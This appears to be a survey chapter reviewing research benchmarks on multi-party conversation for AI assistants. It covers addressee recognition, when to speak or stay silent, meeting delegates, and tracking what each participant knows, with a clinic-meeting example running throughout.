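A name is the easiest clue to an addressee, and models can depend on it too much. *Duplex-MPE* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,000 pairs of conversations between several people and an assistant called Aria. In one version of each pair, somebody asks Aria for something by name, and in the other, only the context shows that the request is for Aria. Given transcripts with speaker names, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose to respond 64.3 percentage points more often when the request named Aria. The versions also differ in some other wording, so the name may not account for the whole gap. The model was also deciding whether to speak, so it could have stayed silent even when it suspected that a request was for Aria.

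Knowing how people are related helps identify who is being addressed when nobody uses a name. *Know Your Role, Take Your Turn* (Jin, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 8,978 utterances from Chinese television drama scripts. A model read the conversation up to a given line and listed everyone the speaker was addressing. In one condition, it also received a list of the characters' relationships, such as parent, spouse or boss. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, so any difference in results should come from the list.

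When given the full relationships between people, GPT-5 mini identified exactly the right addressees 79.5% of the time, up from 73.2%. With much cruder labels, which gave only whether each person was another's superior, peer or inferior, it reached 79.3%. The other three models improved by only about one to three percentage points with the full relationships.

In one scene, Mother Chen says "A-Xin, have a bite", using a nickname for her daughter, Zhang Ai. A model answered that Mother Chen was talking to herself, but correctly chose Zhang Ai when it was given the characters' relationships. This information improved most models' scores by seven or eight points on lines where the speaker addresses somebody by a role, such as "Mom". The hardest lines mention someone other than the addressee, like "I'm curious about what Xiaobao did today". Knowing the relationships helped most models there too,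 perhaps because it made them less likely to guess the person mentioned.

On a smaller set of scripts from well-known English-language series, providing the characters' relationships changed GPT-5 mini's score by less than half a point, which was not significant. It may already have learned them in training. The other models gained between three and eight points.

Jin and colleagues also replaced the characters' names with neutral labels such as "P1". On the Chinese scripts, exact matches for Qwen3-32B fell from 73.1% to 59.4%. Adding the list of relationships raised the figure only to 62.1%, so the names evidently carried information that the list did not. Some names, such as "Liu's mom", state a relationship themselves. Neutral labels don't always reduce accuracy. Hilgert and Niehues trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict next speakers, and its accuracy on AMI rose from 42.0% to 47.9% when they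 replaced identifiers like "MTD011UID" with simple numbered speakers, probably because a meaningless code is harder to keep track of than a number.

Relationships help less with predicting the next speaker. In the Chinese scripts, the next speaker was one of the addressees 77.7% of the time, so a model that identified addressees perfectly would still often be wrong if it predicted that one of them would speak next. Giving GPT-5 mini the relationships raised its accuracy from 54.7% to 57.3%.

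These results suggest giving the clinic's assistant a short list of who does what. If the list shows that Owen deals with the supplier, the assistant is more likely to recognise that "Has the supplier confirmed?" is a question for him. But Jin and colleagues mostly tested family ties, friendships and seniority, and television writers make sure that viewers can follow who is talking to whom. People in real meetings interrupt one another and leave sentences unfinished.

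### An earlier test with a near-chance result

In *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue*, Inoue, Lala and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on manual transcripts of casual three-person discussions in Japanese. The model was given five earlier turns and had to identify who was being addressed as the next speaker, or answer "no one" if anyone could take the turn. It was right in 80.9% of 387 turns. Always answering "no one" would have scored 80.6%.

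The accuracy looks respectable only because 312 of the turns had no specific addressee. In the 75 that did, GPT-4o identified the right person nine times and answered "no one" 60 times. The researchers also used software to estimate where each speaker was looking in the last second of a turn, and added the result to the prompt. This lowered accuracy to 75.2%. The model got 12 of the 75 right, but it also named somebody in 33 of the turns with no specific addressee, up from eight.

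People labelled the gaze data in Fukuda and colleagues' experiment, which may be why the labels helped there. Inoue and colleagues instead used a simple rule based on the angle of the eyes. A wrong label can be worse than no label, so a developer who wants to add gaze to a meeting transcript should first check how accurate the labels are.

GPT-4o also predicted the actual next speaker 46.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two listeners. With fewer than 400 turns, a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

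The contrast with the later results is partly due to how the researchers defined an addressee. Inoue and colleagues counted a turn as addressed only if it explicitly selected the next speaker, which happened in about 20% of turns. Mori and colleagues later had three people label conversations from the same collection using a broader definition, and about 55% of the labels named one person. Owen's "It does" would probably count as addressed to Ruth under the broader definition and to no one under the narrower one. Under the narrower definition, always answering "no one" is a very strong baseline. The definition doesn't explain why GPT-4o missed 60 of the turns that did select somebody, since a model that misunderstood it should have named people too often.

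Missing information better explains some of those errors. In one turn, C asks about Nagoya, and the question is for B because B was about to recommend that city. More of the earlier conversation might have helped there. Fukuda and colleagues' results suggest that five turns provide much of the benefit but not all of it. Hilgert and Niehues found that their trained model did about equally well on AMI with anywhere from 4 to 64 utterances, so the number of turns probably matters less for some models than for others.

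The model itself probably contributed to the errors. In another turn it got wrong, C is listing parts of Osaka, A suggests "Tennoji?", and C looks at A and replies "Not Tennoji, but Namba, I think." The words alone suggest that C is answering A. Inoue and colleagues told GPT-4o to output only a label, so it couldn't reason in writing first. When Fukuda and colleagues turned off written reasoning in Qwen3-14B, its addressee accuracy fell from 52.3% to 47.3%, about what it would have scored by always answering "group".

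Language seems less likely to be the main cause. Mori and colleagues cite a later experiment in which a multimodal model predicted next speakers in the same Japanese collection with an average F₁ above 0.9. The experiment counted only the easier cases, where a single next speaker was identifiable, but it shows that a model can follow such conversations in Japanese. The type of conversation may matter more. In an AMI meeting, a project manager leads and assigned roles make some speakers easier to predict, while the Japanese groups were chatting with no decision to reach.

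The two experiments differ in all these ways at once, so comparing their scores can't show how much each difference matters. A tester could run one model on both collections with the same definition of an addressee and the same number of earlier turns, then change one of these at a time.

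## Deciding when to speak and when to stay silent

Even if an assistant can predict who is likely to speak next, it still has to decide whether to speak itself. Suppose the clinic's assistant can speak aloud in Ruth's meeting. If it treats every pause as its turn, as assistants built for one user often do, it will talk after nearly every sentence. If it waits to hear its name, it may say nothing when Dalia promises to check the backups by a date that is a public holiday. Tests have found some models talking far too much and others missing half their chances to speak. Part of the difference comes from how the testers decide when a model should have spoken.

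### Four kinds of pause

*Speak or Stay Silent* (Bhagtani, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tests this decision at individual pauses in a conversation. After an utterance, a model plays a participant k other than the speaker. Given the conversation so far, C = (u₁, u₂, …, u_t), the model outputs a decision d_k, which is either "speak" or "silent". The correct answer is "speak" if k produced the next utterance in the transcript and "silent" if somebody else did.

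They sort these decision points into four cases. The examples in the table are invented.

| Case | Right choice | Example for the clinic's assistant | Decision points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly addressed | Speak | Ruth asks the assistant what day the 12th is | 24,307 |
| Expected to contribute | Speak | The assistant has just read out the supplier's terms, and Owen says "That can't be right" | 35,089 |
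| Uninvolved | Silent | Ruth asks Dalia about the backups | 22,207 |
| Mentioned but not addressed | Silent | Owen tells Femi that the assistant still has the old date in its notes | 38,557 |

Of the 120,160 decision points, 99,290 come from earnings calls, 11,900 from the AMI meetings and 8,970 from *Friends*. The right choice is "speak" in about half of them.

### How eight models chose

Bhagtani and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and six open-weight models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result without extra training, with 64.5% balanced accuracy on the earnings calls. It scored 61.0% on AMI and 60.5% on *Friends*. The open-weight models scored between 42.6% and 56.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

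Most of the models spoke too often. On the earnings calls, Llama-3.1-8B spoke 97% of the time when someone had addressed it directly, but it stayed silent only 21% of the time when it was uninvolved and 5% of the time when someone had merely mentioned it. Giving the models their instructions twice changed balanced accuracy by less than three points, so the errors probably weren't just a result of overlooking the instructions. The researchers concluded that models consistently fail at this task without training for it.

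### How people did on the same test

Whether 60% counts as failure depends on how well people do. Three people did the same task at 360 decision points from *Friends*, 60 from the "uninvolved" case and 100 from each of the other three. Their balanced accuracy averaged 63.8%. They got only 27.7% right when the character was mentioned but not addressed, though they did well on the other three cases.

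Gemini's 60.5% isn't directly comparable with this, because the two sets have different mixes of cases. The hard case makes up about 88% of the "silent" decisions in the full *Friends* data but only 100 of 160 in the sample that people judged. Reweighting Gemini's score on each case to match the sample gives

½ × [(82.5 + 80.6)/2 + (60 × 86.7 + 100 × 34.1)/160] = ½ × (81.6 + 53.8) ≈ 67.7%.

The table shows the same calculation for some other models. Only the people's overall score is a published result.

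| *Friends*, % correct | Addressed | Expected | Uninvolved | Mentioned | Balanced accuracy, sample's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of three) | 82.7 | 79.0 | 78.3 | 27.7 | 63.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5 | 80.6 | 86.7 | 34.1 | 67.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 84.9 | 60.0 | 18.7 | 61.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1 | 85.3 | 50.0 | 16.0 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 100.0 | 63.2 | 86.7 | 69.4 | 78.7 |

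Gemini's lead over people is small enough to be due to chance, and its scores come from the whole test set, not just the 360 points on which people were scored. But nothing here suggests that Gemini was worse than people at this task. Nobody measured people on the meetings or the earnings calls, so "fail" may still be a fair description there.

People score so low on the fourth case partly because the label records what one person did, not every choice that would have been acceptable. If Ruth asks "Any objections?", Dalia and Femi could both reasonably answer, but whoever speaks first is labeled "speak" and the other "silent". The problem is worse for the models, which are instructed to speak when a question goes to the whole group and the participant belongs to it. A model that follows this rule will be marked wrong for everyone in the group except the person who answered.

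In an even odder published example, Joey and Chandler have found a videotape with Monica's name on it in her ex-boyfriend's apartment, and Chandler says "Get there faster Joey!" Joey gasps but says nothing. The benchmark labels this "mentioned but not addressed", although its own explanation describes the remark as directed at Joey. Anyone who thought he might answer would be marked wrong. The three people agreed only moderately (kappa 0.49), which also suggests that many of these pauses have no single right answer.

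Testers can avoid some of this by deciding in advance when the assistant should speak. Ma and colleagues tell their assistant, Aria, to respond only when somebody addresses it directly and asks something it can answer, and to stay silent if another person has already answered. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a speech agent that speaks only when a group misses or misstates a fact in a shared document, after giving people a chance to correct it themselves. Testers can then check the document to see whether the agent was right to speak. For example, if the clinic's calendar marks the 12th as a holiday, an assistant has good reason to speak up after "We can check those by the 12th", whatever the people in the original meeting did next.

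### What training changes

Bhagtani and colleagues fine-tuned the six open-weight models on part of their data and report gains of up to 23 percentage points in balanced accuracy. That figure matches Mistral-7B's gain on AMI, from 48.9% to 72.3%. Their results show a larger gain for Qwen3-4B on the earnings calls, from 42.6% to 69.3%, though part of it only brought the model up to chance. The exception was gpt-oss-20b, which barely improved.

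Fine-tuning mainly taught the models to stay silent. On *Friends*, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 16% to 69% when someone had only mentioned the character, but lowered it from 85% to 63% when the character was expected to contribute. Qwen3-8B's score in the latter case fell from 87% to 48%. The three people tested scored only 28% when the character was merely mentioned, so Llama more likely learned how the show's writers assign lines than became better than people at judging when to speak.

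Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026), in *When2Speak*, found the same shift towards silence with invented conversations. They took 16,000 questions and answers from Yahoo Answers and had GPT-4 Turbo turn each into a discussion between two to six people and an AI assistant. The assistant speaks at only about 14% of its opportunities, and in 86% of those cases nobody has addressed it. They measure the two kinds of mistake separately:

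false interruption rate = times it spoke when it should have been silent / all times it should have been silent

missed intervention rate = times it was silent when it should have spoken / all times it should have spoken.

Prompted models varied widely. Qwen3-4B interrupted at 90% of the points where it should have been silent, while Qwen3-8B never spoke. Fine-tuning cut the interruption rate to about 4 or 5% for most of the open-weight models, but they then stayed silent about half the times they should have spoken.

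The researchers next trained the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training favours those that earn a higher reward. Their reward was

R = R_accuracy + R_timing + R_type − λ R_necessity.

The first term rewards correct choices, the second gives partial credit for speaking slightly early, the third rewards a suitable kind of contribution, and the last is an extra penalty for interrupting, with weight λ. The model became much more talkative, which a penalty for interrupting can't explain, so the change presumably came from the other terms.

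The rates alone make the result look better than it is, because silence is the right choice far more often than speech. The last two columns of this table use the 14% figure to estimate outcomes over 100 opportunities.

| Llama-3.1-8B | False interruption rate | Missed intervention rate | Wanted contributions per 100 | Unwanted contributions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 73.1% | 12.8% | 12 | 63 |
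| Fine-tuned | 4.4% | 52.1% | 7 | 4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 18.6% | 11 | 20 |

After reinforcement learning, nearly two thirds of the model's contributions are unwanted. It makes about 16 more interruptions than the fine-tuned version, but fewer than 5 more useful contributions. That is worthwhile only if missing a useful contribution is at least about three and a half times as bad as interrupting.

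This is a matter of costs as well as ability. Suppose an assistant puts the probability that the group wants its contribution at p, an unwanted interruption costs c_i, and a missed contribution costs c_m. Speaking has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_i and silence has an expected cost of p·c_m, so it should speak when

p > c_i / (c_i + c_m).

If Femi is about to put the wrong date on the door, c_m is high and the assistant should speak even when it is unsure. If the assistant could only add a detail about the supplier's terms, it should usually wait. Two assistants with the same judgement can have different thresholds for speaking, and a single score for "knowing when to speak" doesn't separate the two.

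GPT-4 Turbo placed the assistant's lines in these conversations, so the labels for when the assistant should speak come from a single model. Nobody asked people in a real discussion whether they wanted to hear from the assistant.

### A stand-in for an absent participant

An assistant can also attend on someone's behalf. If Owen can't come to the meeting, he could brief a delegate on what the supplier has said and have it speak for him. Deciding when to speak is harder for a delegate than for an ordinary assistant, because it must recognise when Owen in particular would have spoken.

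In *Meeting Delegate*, Hu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used 61 transcripts of real project meetings to build a benchmark for deciding when to speak. They cut each transcript just before a participant's contribution, gave a model that person's briefing, and checked whether it responded. GPT-4o responded in 77.3% of 846 cases. It responded in 94.3% of cases where the person had been prompted by name, but in only 61.3% of those where the person had spoken uninvited.

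The silence test uses the same transcript but has the delegate represent someone who wasn't involved in that exchange. Only the represented person and their briefing change, so the two cases form a matched pair. GPT-4o correctly stayed silent in 73.6% of 294 such cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro was more cautious, responding in 60.8% of the cases that called for a response and staying silent in 81.7% of those that called for silence. Llama3-70B responded in 96.2% but stayed silent in only 37.0%. These models are old now, but the comparison shows why a response rate means little without a silence rate.

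Delegates that respond to a name also depend on the transcript spelling it correctly. When the researchers replaced the person's name with a similar-sounding word, as when software transcribes "Jisen" as "Jason", GPT-4o's response rate fell from 94.3% to 68.0%.

### CAPA and its record of the meeting

Khan, Kirstein and colleagues (2026), in *Speak for Me*, tried to improve on such delegates with a system called CAPA. It splits the job between several calls to a language model:

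1. One call updates a written record of the meeting. This lists the current topic, decisions and open questions, each person's position, the points people have already made, and who has the floor.
2. Another decides whether to speak and, if so, which point from the briefing to make. Three helper calls rank the points, check them for repetition and judge whether somebody else is better placed to speak.
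3. If the answer is to speak, a further call phrases the point in the absent person's style.
4. Once the meeting has moved on, two judges compare what happened with the system's forecast and with its action, and a last call corrects the record.

In one AMI meeting, the group asks "Are LEDs beneath the buttons?" A delegate representing the interface designer saw only the transcript and stayed silent because it found no cue for the designer to speak. CAPA's record showed an open question to the group, a designer well placed to answer it, and an unused point in the briefing about where to put LEDs. CAPA suggested putting them around or inside the buttons. The real designer's next words were "Yeah, around the buttons, or in the buttons even."

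The test replays 137 AMI meetings. A model first picks out substantial ideas that the represented person contributed in the last 40% of each meeting. For each idea, the delegate starts at the turn that prompted it and has five turns in which to speak. It earns credit if it makes the same point within those turns without inventing or repeating anything. The table gives the results for 1,126 of these episodes, with both delegates using GPT-4o.

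| | Transcript only | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| Silent throughout | 51.4% | 2.5% |
| Spoke and earned credit | 26.1% | 52.2% |
| Spoke without earning credit | 22.5% | 45.3% |
| F₁ for choosing when to speak | 38.1 | 63.0 |

Most of the fall in silence from about 51% seems to come from parts of the system other than the record, such as the separate decision step and its instructions, although Khan and colleagues credit the record. On 20 of the meetings, they replaced the record and the step that corrects it with a longer stretch of transcript. This version stayed silent in 10.9% of episodes, compared with 2.1% for the full system on the same meetings. The record mattered more for what the delegate said. Without it, credited contributions fell from 50.5% to 28.1%, close to the transcript-only delegate's score.

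CAPA's slowness is a serious obstacle to using it live. Excluding an artificial delay in the test software, it took 11 seconds on average to decide and respond, and 17 seconds when it had to query the model about whether to speak. By then, somebody else would probably have answered the question about LEDs. In a replayed meeting the delay does no harm, and nobody can react to what the delegate says. Hu and colleagues tested their simpler delegate in staged live meetings, where the fastest version took about five seconds.

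### Whether CAPA interrupted more

CAPA spoke at 37 of 110 sampled decisions, so constant talking doesn't explain why its "silent throughout" rate fell to 2.5%. Its F₁ score also rose, which would be unlikely if it had been adding speech at random.

But the test can't measure how often the delegate would interrupt over a whole meeting. Every episode is built around something the absent person really said, so the delegate never faces a long stretch in which that person had nothing to add. If Owen would have spoken twice in an hour, the delegate might have hundreds of chances to interrupt, but the test covers only a few turns around each of his contributions.

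Interruptions are measured only indirectly. The F₁ score counts speaking at the wrong point inside a window but combines this with missed turns. The rate of off-topic contributions was about five percentage points higher than with the transcript-only delegate. A judge model rated the appropriateness of CAPA's choices at 88.8 out of 100 on average, but the judge was GPT-4o, which had also made the choices. The researchers compared some of the judge's assessments with people's and found good agreement (kappa 0.71), but that check covered questions such as whether two remarks make the same point, not whether it was appropriate to speak.

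In 45.3% of episodes, CAPA spoke but received no credit. Some of these contributions came too late or left out a detail, and others made a reasonable point from the briefing that the real person didn't happen to make, so not all of them were interruptions. A better test would run the delegate through complete meetings, including some in which the absent person hardly spoke, and have people mark each contribution as welcome or not. The swapped-person cases in *Meeting Delegate* are a partial version of this test.

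### Why some tests find too much speech and others too much silence

The two main results largely agree on AMI, the one set of meetings that both used, although Bhagtani and colleagues found that most models talk too much and Khan and colleagues found that a prompted delegate is silent half the time. On AMI, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose to speak in 52.5% of the cases where someone had addressed the participant directly and 39.3% of those where the participant was expected to contribute. When these cases are weighted by how common they are, it missed about 57% of the turns that the person really took, close to the transcript-only delegate's 51.4%. The small open-weight models had the strongest tendency to talk.

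The choice of cases explains much of the remaining difference between the two tests' results. About half of the decision points in *Speak or Stay Silent* call for silence, so a talkative model makes many mistakes that show up in its results. Every episode in the CAPA test contains something worth saying, so silence is the most visible mistake and most of the harm from talking goes unmeasured.

The instructions also differ in whether they favor speech or silence. The prompt in *Speak or Stay Silent* lists nine situations that call for speech and four that call for silence, and the model only has to output a decision. A delegate also has to produce a remark that fits its briefing, and it will stay quiet if it has none. Running GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same AMI pauses, once with each set of instructions, would show how much of the difference comes from the wording.

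### Giving the assistant a role

How often an assistant should speak depends on what the group wants from it. If Dalia hasn't said whether she accepts the 18th, a facilitator should step in, but a note-taker probably shouldn't. *Adaptive Turn-Taking for Real-time Multi-Party Voice Agents* (Mitra, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes ModeratorLM, a voice agent trained to adjust its timing to a written description of its role. It processes speech in chunks of up to three seconds, along with a transcript, and decides after each chunk whether to speak.

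In one matched pair of examples, two speakers have each made one remark about leadership, and the agent plays a 46-year-old news anchor. When the role describes the anchor as "crisp, authoritative", the agent plans in its written reasoning to make a statement that gives the discussion some structure, but when the role says "composed, non-intrusive", it decides to let the others continue.

On recordings of real meetings, a version of the model trained on the same conversations without roles took 33% of the turns it should have taken, and 58% of the turns it took were right. Training with roles raised these figures to 51% and 77%, and letting the model reason in writing first raised them to 74% and 81%. However, nobody in those meetings had been playing an assistant, so the researchers picked the participant who behaved most like one and had a role description generated for that person. If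 the description reflects how the person behaved in the meeting, the model is given part of the answer.

Mitra and colleagues also found their model using a shortcut. In one version of the test, they cut the speech into two-second chunks but always ended a chunk where the assistant was due to speak, so the last chunk before its turn was usually shorter than the others. On invented conversations, the share of turns caught by the version of the model without written reasoning rose from 57% to 78%, because it could use the short chunk as a cue to speak. A live meeting has no such cue. The results for the version that reasoned first hardly changed, so it was probably relying more on the conversation.

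Both versions depended heavily on the transcript. Without it, the share of turns they caught fell from 57% to 14% in one version and from 82% to 42% in the other. Like the models that had to identify addressees and next speakers, they apparently got much less from the sound than from the words.

### Group chats without turns

In a written group chat, anyone can post at any time, so an agent has no pause to wait for before speaking. Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025), in *Time to Talk*, built an agent for this setting and had it play Mafia, a game in which most players try to identify the secret "mafia" members and vote them out. Timing matters in the game because saying too much or too little can look suspicious.

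The agent repeatedly prompts a language model to decide whether to send a message now. The prompt encourages talking if the agent has sent less than 1/n of the messages, where n is the number of active players, and listening if it has sent more. The agent also waits one second per word before posting, to imitate typing. In 21 games with 64 people, it sent an average of 4.28 messages per daytime round, compared with 4.54 for a human player, and the gaps between its messages were similar to those between people's messages.

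The matching message counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the 1/n rule would keep the agent near the average even if it couldn't tell when a message was useful. An equal share is also the wrong target in many work meetings. Four people meeting with the clinic's assistant would probably switch it off if it made a fifth of the remarks.

After each game, 59.6% of the players correctly identified the agent, while random guessing among roughly seven others would be right only about 15% of the time. Eckhaus and colleagues nevertheless see the result as a sign that people found the agent hard to spot. Its wording may have given it away more than its timing, since its messages averaged 11 words and people's averaged 4. Players rated its timing 3.2 out of 5 and its overall similarity to a human 2.6. The agent ran on Llama-3.1-8B, so a larger model might have been harder to detect.

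*Beyond What to Say* (2026) times an agent's messages in a similar game, Werewolf, by how strongly the agent would want to express a thought at that moment, rather than by how much it has already said. A model rates each thought from 1 to 5. A 2 means speaking only if there is a noticeable pause and nobody else seems to want the turn, a 4 means speaking as soon as the current speaker finishes, and a 5 means interrupting. A correction to the date on the clinic's door might deserve a 4 or 5, and a comment on the supplier's terms might deserve a 2.

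## Tracking what each participant knows and may be told

Once an assistant decides to speak, it has to fit what it says to its listeners. When Femi asks about the date, the right reply depends on what he missed, who else knows he missed it, and what he may be told. Researchers first tested models by asking them questions about people's beliefs, and later by giving them tasks in which they had to take those beliefs into account.

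### One absence, several beliefs

Suppose Ruth and Owen saw Femi leave to take his call, but Dalia was checking the calendar and didn't notice. Suppose also that Dalia gave a second reason for the delay, which is that the technician who runs the backups is having an operation that week. When Femi sits down again, each person believes the following.

| | Thinks the switch is on | Thinks Femi expects it on | Knows about the operation |
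|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | the 18th | the 14th | yes |
| Owen | the 18th | the 14th | yes |
| Dalia | the 18th | the 18th | yes |
| Femi | the 14th | the 14th | no |

Psychologists call a belief about the world, such as what the date is, a first-order belief, and a belief about someone else's belief a second-order belief. Dalia is right about the date but wrong about what Femi believes, so she has no reason to correct him. If Ruth and Owen leave to phone the supplier, an assistant that tracks only who knows the date might leave the correction to Dalia, and Femi would put up the wrong notice.

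The assistant could tell Femi, "The date moved to the 18th while you were out, and Owen is giving the supplier the same date." It should leave out the operation. Femi needs the date for his notice, but he doesn't need to know about a colleague's health, which Dalia mentioned only to the people in the room. If he asks why the date moved, the assistant can say that Dalia's team needs until the 16th. If Ruth asks the same question in private, it can mention the operation, because she heard Dalia talk about it.

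### FANToM and its all-or-nothing score

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built around departures like Femi's. In its 256 conversations, written by an early OpenAI model, people come and go while the others keep chatting. In one, Kailey goes to get coffee while Linda tells David and Sally about her golden retriever.

For each fact that somebody missed, a model gets six types of question. Two ask what Kailey believes about the breed, one as an open question and one with two answer choices. Two ask for lists, one of everyone who could say what breed the dog is and one of everyone who knows that it is a golden retriever. The last two ask the same things about each person separately, as yes-or-no questions. The correct answers to all six types depend on who heard Linda.

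Asking about the same fact in several ways exposes shortcuts. The right answer about Kailey's belief always leaves out what she missed, so a model could get every such question right by always choosing the less informative option. That shortcut wouldn't help it name David and Sally as people who know what she missed. The strictest score gives credit only if a model answers every type of question about a fact correctly.

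GPT-4, reasoning step by step, scored 26.6% on a version of this measure that leaves out the free-form question, while students scored 87.5% (28 of 32 sets). The gap is probably somewhat smaller than these scores suggest, because the students answered only three types of question and so had fewer chances to make a mistake.

When models listed who knew a fact, they more often included someone who had missed it than left out someone who had heard it. A meeting assistant that wrongly includes people leaves them uninformed, and one that wrongly omits people tells them things they already know. Step-by-step reasoning made wrong inclusions rarer but, in most models, made wrong omissions more common.

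### Newer models on the same test

In *Social World Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on 64 of the conversations. They also had OpenAI's o3, which did not see the questions, write a record of what each person had observed, done and thought at every step of each conversation. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which each model answered every question correctly.

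| | Conversation only | Conversation and written record |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.4 | 41.5 |
| GPT-4o | 39.6 | 49.1 |
| o3-mini | 5.7 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| o1 | 41.5 | 62.3 |

These scores understate how often the models answered individual questions correctly. There were about 17 questions per conversation, so a model that got each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get all of them right in only 0.95¹⁷, or about 42%, of conversations. With so few conversations, the standard error on a score near 40% is at least six points, so the difference between o1 and GPT-4o without the record means little. The stronger evidence is that all five models did better with the record of who had heard what, which suggests that working this out was part of their difficulty.

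Longer reasoning doesn't reliably have the same effect. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) found in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* that asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score from 11.1% to 40.7%. But o3-mini, which is trained to reason, scored between 0% and 1.9% at every reasoning effort setting.

Some errors have little to do with beliefs. In a conversation discussed in *Mind the Perspective* (2026), Victor leaves and returns. A model was asked who Victor believes joined the conversation later. The answer is Victor himself, but the model didn't connect his return with joining later.

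Scores are much higher when each question is counted separately. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o averaged 80.0% on FANToM with a system that tracks and verifies the conversation's state, and 74.7% without the verification. All these models are older than the best ones of late 2026, which probably do better but may also have trained on the conversations, since they have been public since 2023.

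### Writing the beliefs down

A model can correctly answer a question about what one person believes and still be wrong about what that person thinks someone else believes. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) tests for such errors by having models write out the beliefs of everyone in a short story. In its opening example, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model correctly answers that Bob will look in the box, but its list of beliefs is wrong about where Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is. Bob didn't see her move it, so he should think that she also believes it is in the box.

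The benchmark has 895 stories and 22,343 beliefs. In the first stage, a model extracts the beliefs from a story, and the researchers compare them with a reference list. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an F₁ of 61.6%. In the second stage, models label beliefs from the reference list. They correctly identified beliefs as private, shared or public only 56 to 75% of the time, and most did worst on shared beliefs.

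Writing down beliefs and answering questions were fairly separate skills. Gemma-3 27B ranked second of nine models at extracting beliefs but last at answering questions about the same stories, scoring 54.0%. Some models answered every question about a story correctly but listed a character as knowing about something that happened in that character's absence.

The extraction scores are hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and its F₁ was only 72.9% when Bawatneh and colleagues compared its lists with people's on 21 other stories. Using a different model to judge the matches raised the scores by 14 to 19 points. The ranking and the finding that models have trouble with who knows what changed much less.

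### Telling the right people

Answering a question about Femi's beliefs is easier than noticing, without being asked, that he needs to be told something. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the harder ability in 160 workplace scenarios, each with three to five AI agents that all run on the same model. In one scenario, agents for a manager, human resources and finance plan layoffs. The human resources agent knows that an employee is on protected leave and must not reveal it.

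Each agent starts with its own facts and a policy for sharing them. It may tell everyone some facts, may send others only in private messages, and must keep the rest secret. It also has a goal and a guide to which role knows about which subject. The agents take turns, up to 60 in total, and address each message either to everyone or to named recipients. GPT-5.2 then reads the transcript and scores four things:

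- **Sharing:** whether agents told the right people the facts they were allowed to share, through the right channel.
- **Seeking:** whether they asked the right person for facts they needed. Being told without asking doesn't count.
- **Speed:** how early they received those facts.
- **Violations:** how often they revealed restricted information.

The combined score for a scenario is a geometric mean. With S for sharing, Q for seeking, E for speed and V for violations, it amounts to

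(S × Q × E × (1 − V))^(1/4).

Because the four parts multiply, a very low value in one of them pulls the whole score down.

The researchers compared four prompts. The basic one tells the agent to pursue its goal and use private messages for sensitive matters. A second adds a privacy checklist to go through before each message. The other two ask the model to reason about the other agents. With the "coach" prompt, a separate call to the model analyses what each other agent knows, wants and thinks. With the "belief" prompt, the agent keeps its own running record of these things. These are the results for GPT-5, the best of the six models.

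| | Sharing | Seeking | Speed | Violations | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.751 | 0.216 | 0.981 | 0.081 | 0.526 |
| Privacy checklist | 0.751 | 0.252 | 0.925 | 0.038 | 0.592 |
| Coach | 0.776 | 0.288 | 0.986 | 0.055 | 0.621 |
| Belief record | 0.767 | 0.278 | 0.992 | 0.076 | 0.605 |

GPT-5's top score of 62% is an average of scenario scores, not the share of situations it handled properly. Most of the shortfall comes from seeking. Putting the coach row's averages into the formula gives about 0.68, and perfect seeking would raise that to about 0.92. The 0.68 is a little above the published figure because the researchers score each scenario before averaging.

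YS and colleagues conclude that models are bad at turning a broad goal into a well-aimed question. Across all the models, 80% of the questions that agents failed were ones they had never asked about. But GPT-5's speed score of nearly 1 means its agents usually received what they needed in the opening rounds, and an agent that already has a fact has no reason to ask for it. Some of the seeking scores may therefore be low because the agents' colleagues had volunteered everything. Counting only the facts that nobody had volunteered would show how much this lowered the scores.

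### Whether thinking about the others helped

Both prompts about the other agents raised the combined score of all six models. GPT-4o gained the most, rising from 0.153 to 0.402 with the belief record, while its violations fell from 9.2% to 2.7%. GPT-5 gained less. For GPT-5, the privacy checklist, which has no questions about what others think, produced most of the improvement and the fewest violations.

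To test whether keeping any organised notes would help, the researchers had GPT-4o keep a record of the same size about its own plans instead of the others' beliefs. Its combined score was 0.329, so notes alone explain much of the gain but not all of it. The record of beliefs led to better sharing and fewer violations (2.7% against 7.1%), while the record of plans led to more of the right questions. This is good evidence that attending to what others know helps GPT-4o beyond the benefit of keeping notes. The researchers did not run the same comparison on GPT-5, which had less to gain.

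The agents' instructions also stated which facts were secret, an advantage that a meeting assistant would often lack. Nobody at the clinic tells the assistant that the technician's operation is private, so it would have to infer this from the subject and from who was in the room when Dalia brought it up.

### Agreeing without talking

People sometimes have to coordinate without communicating. If two friends lose each other in a city, each may go to the main station because it is the obvious place to meet. Game theorists call such a choice a Schelling point. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to test whether models take account of what a partner knows.

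Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win if they choose the same word. In one game, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on who knows what:

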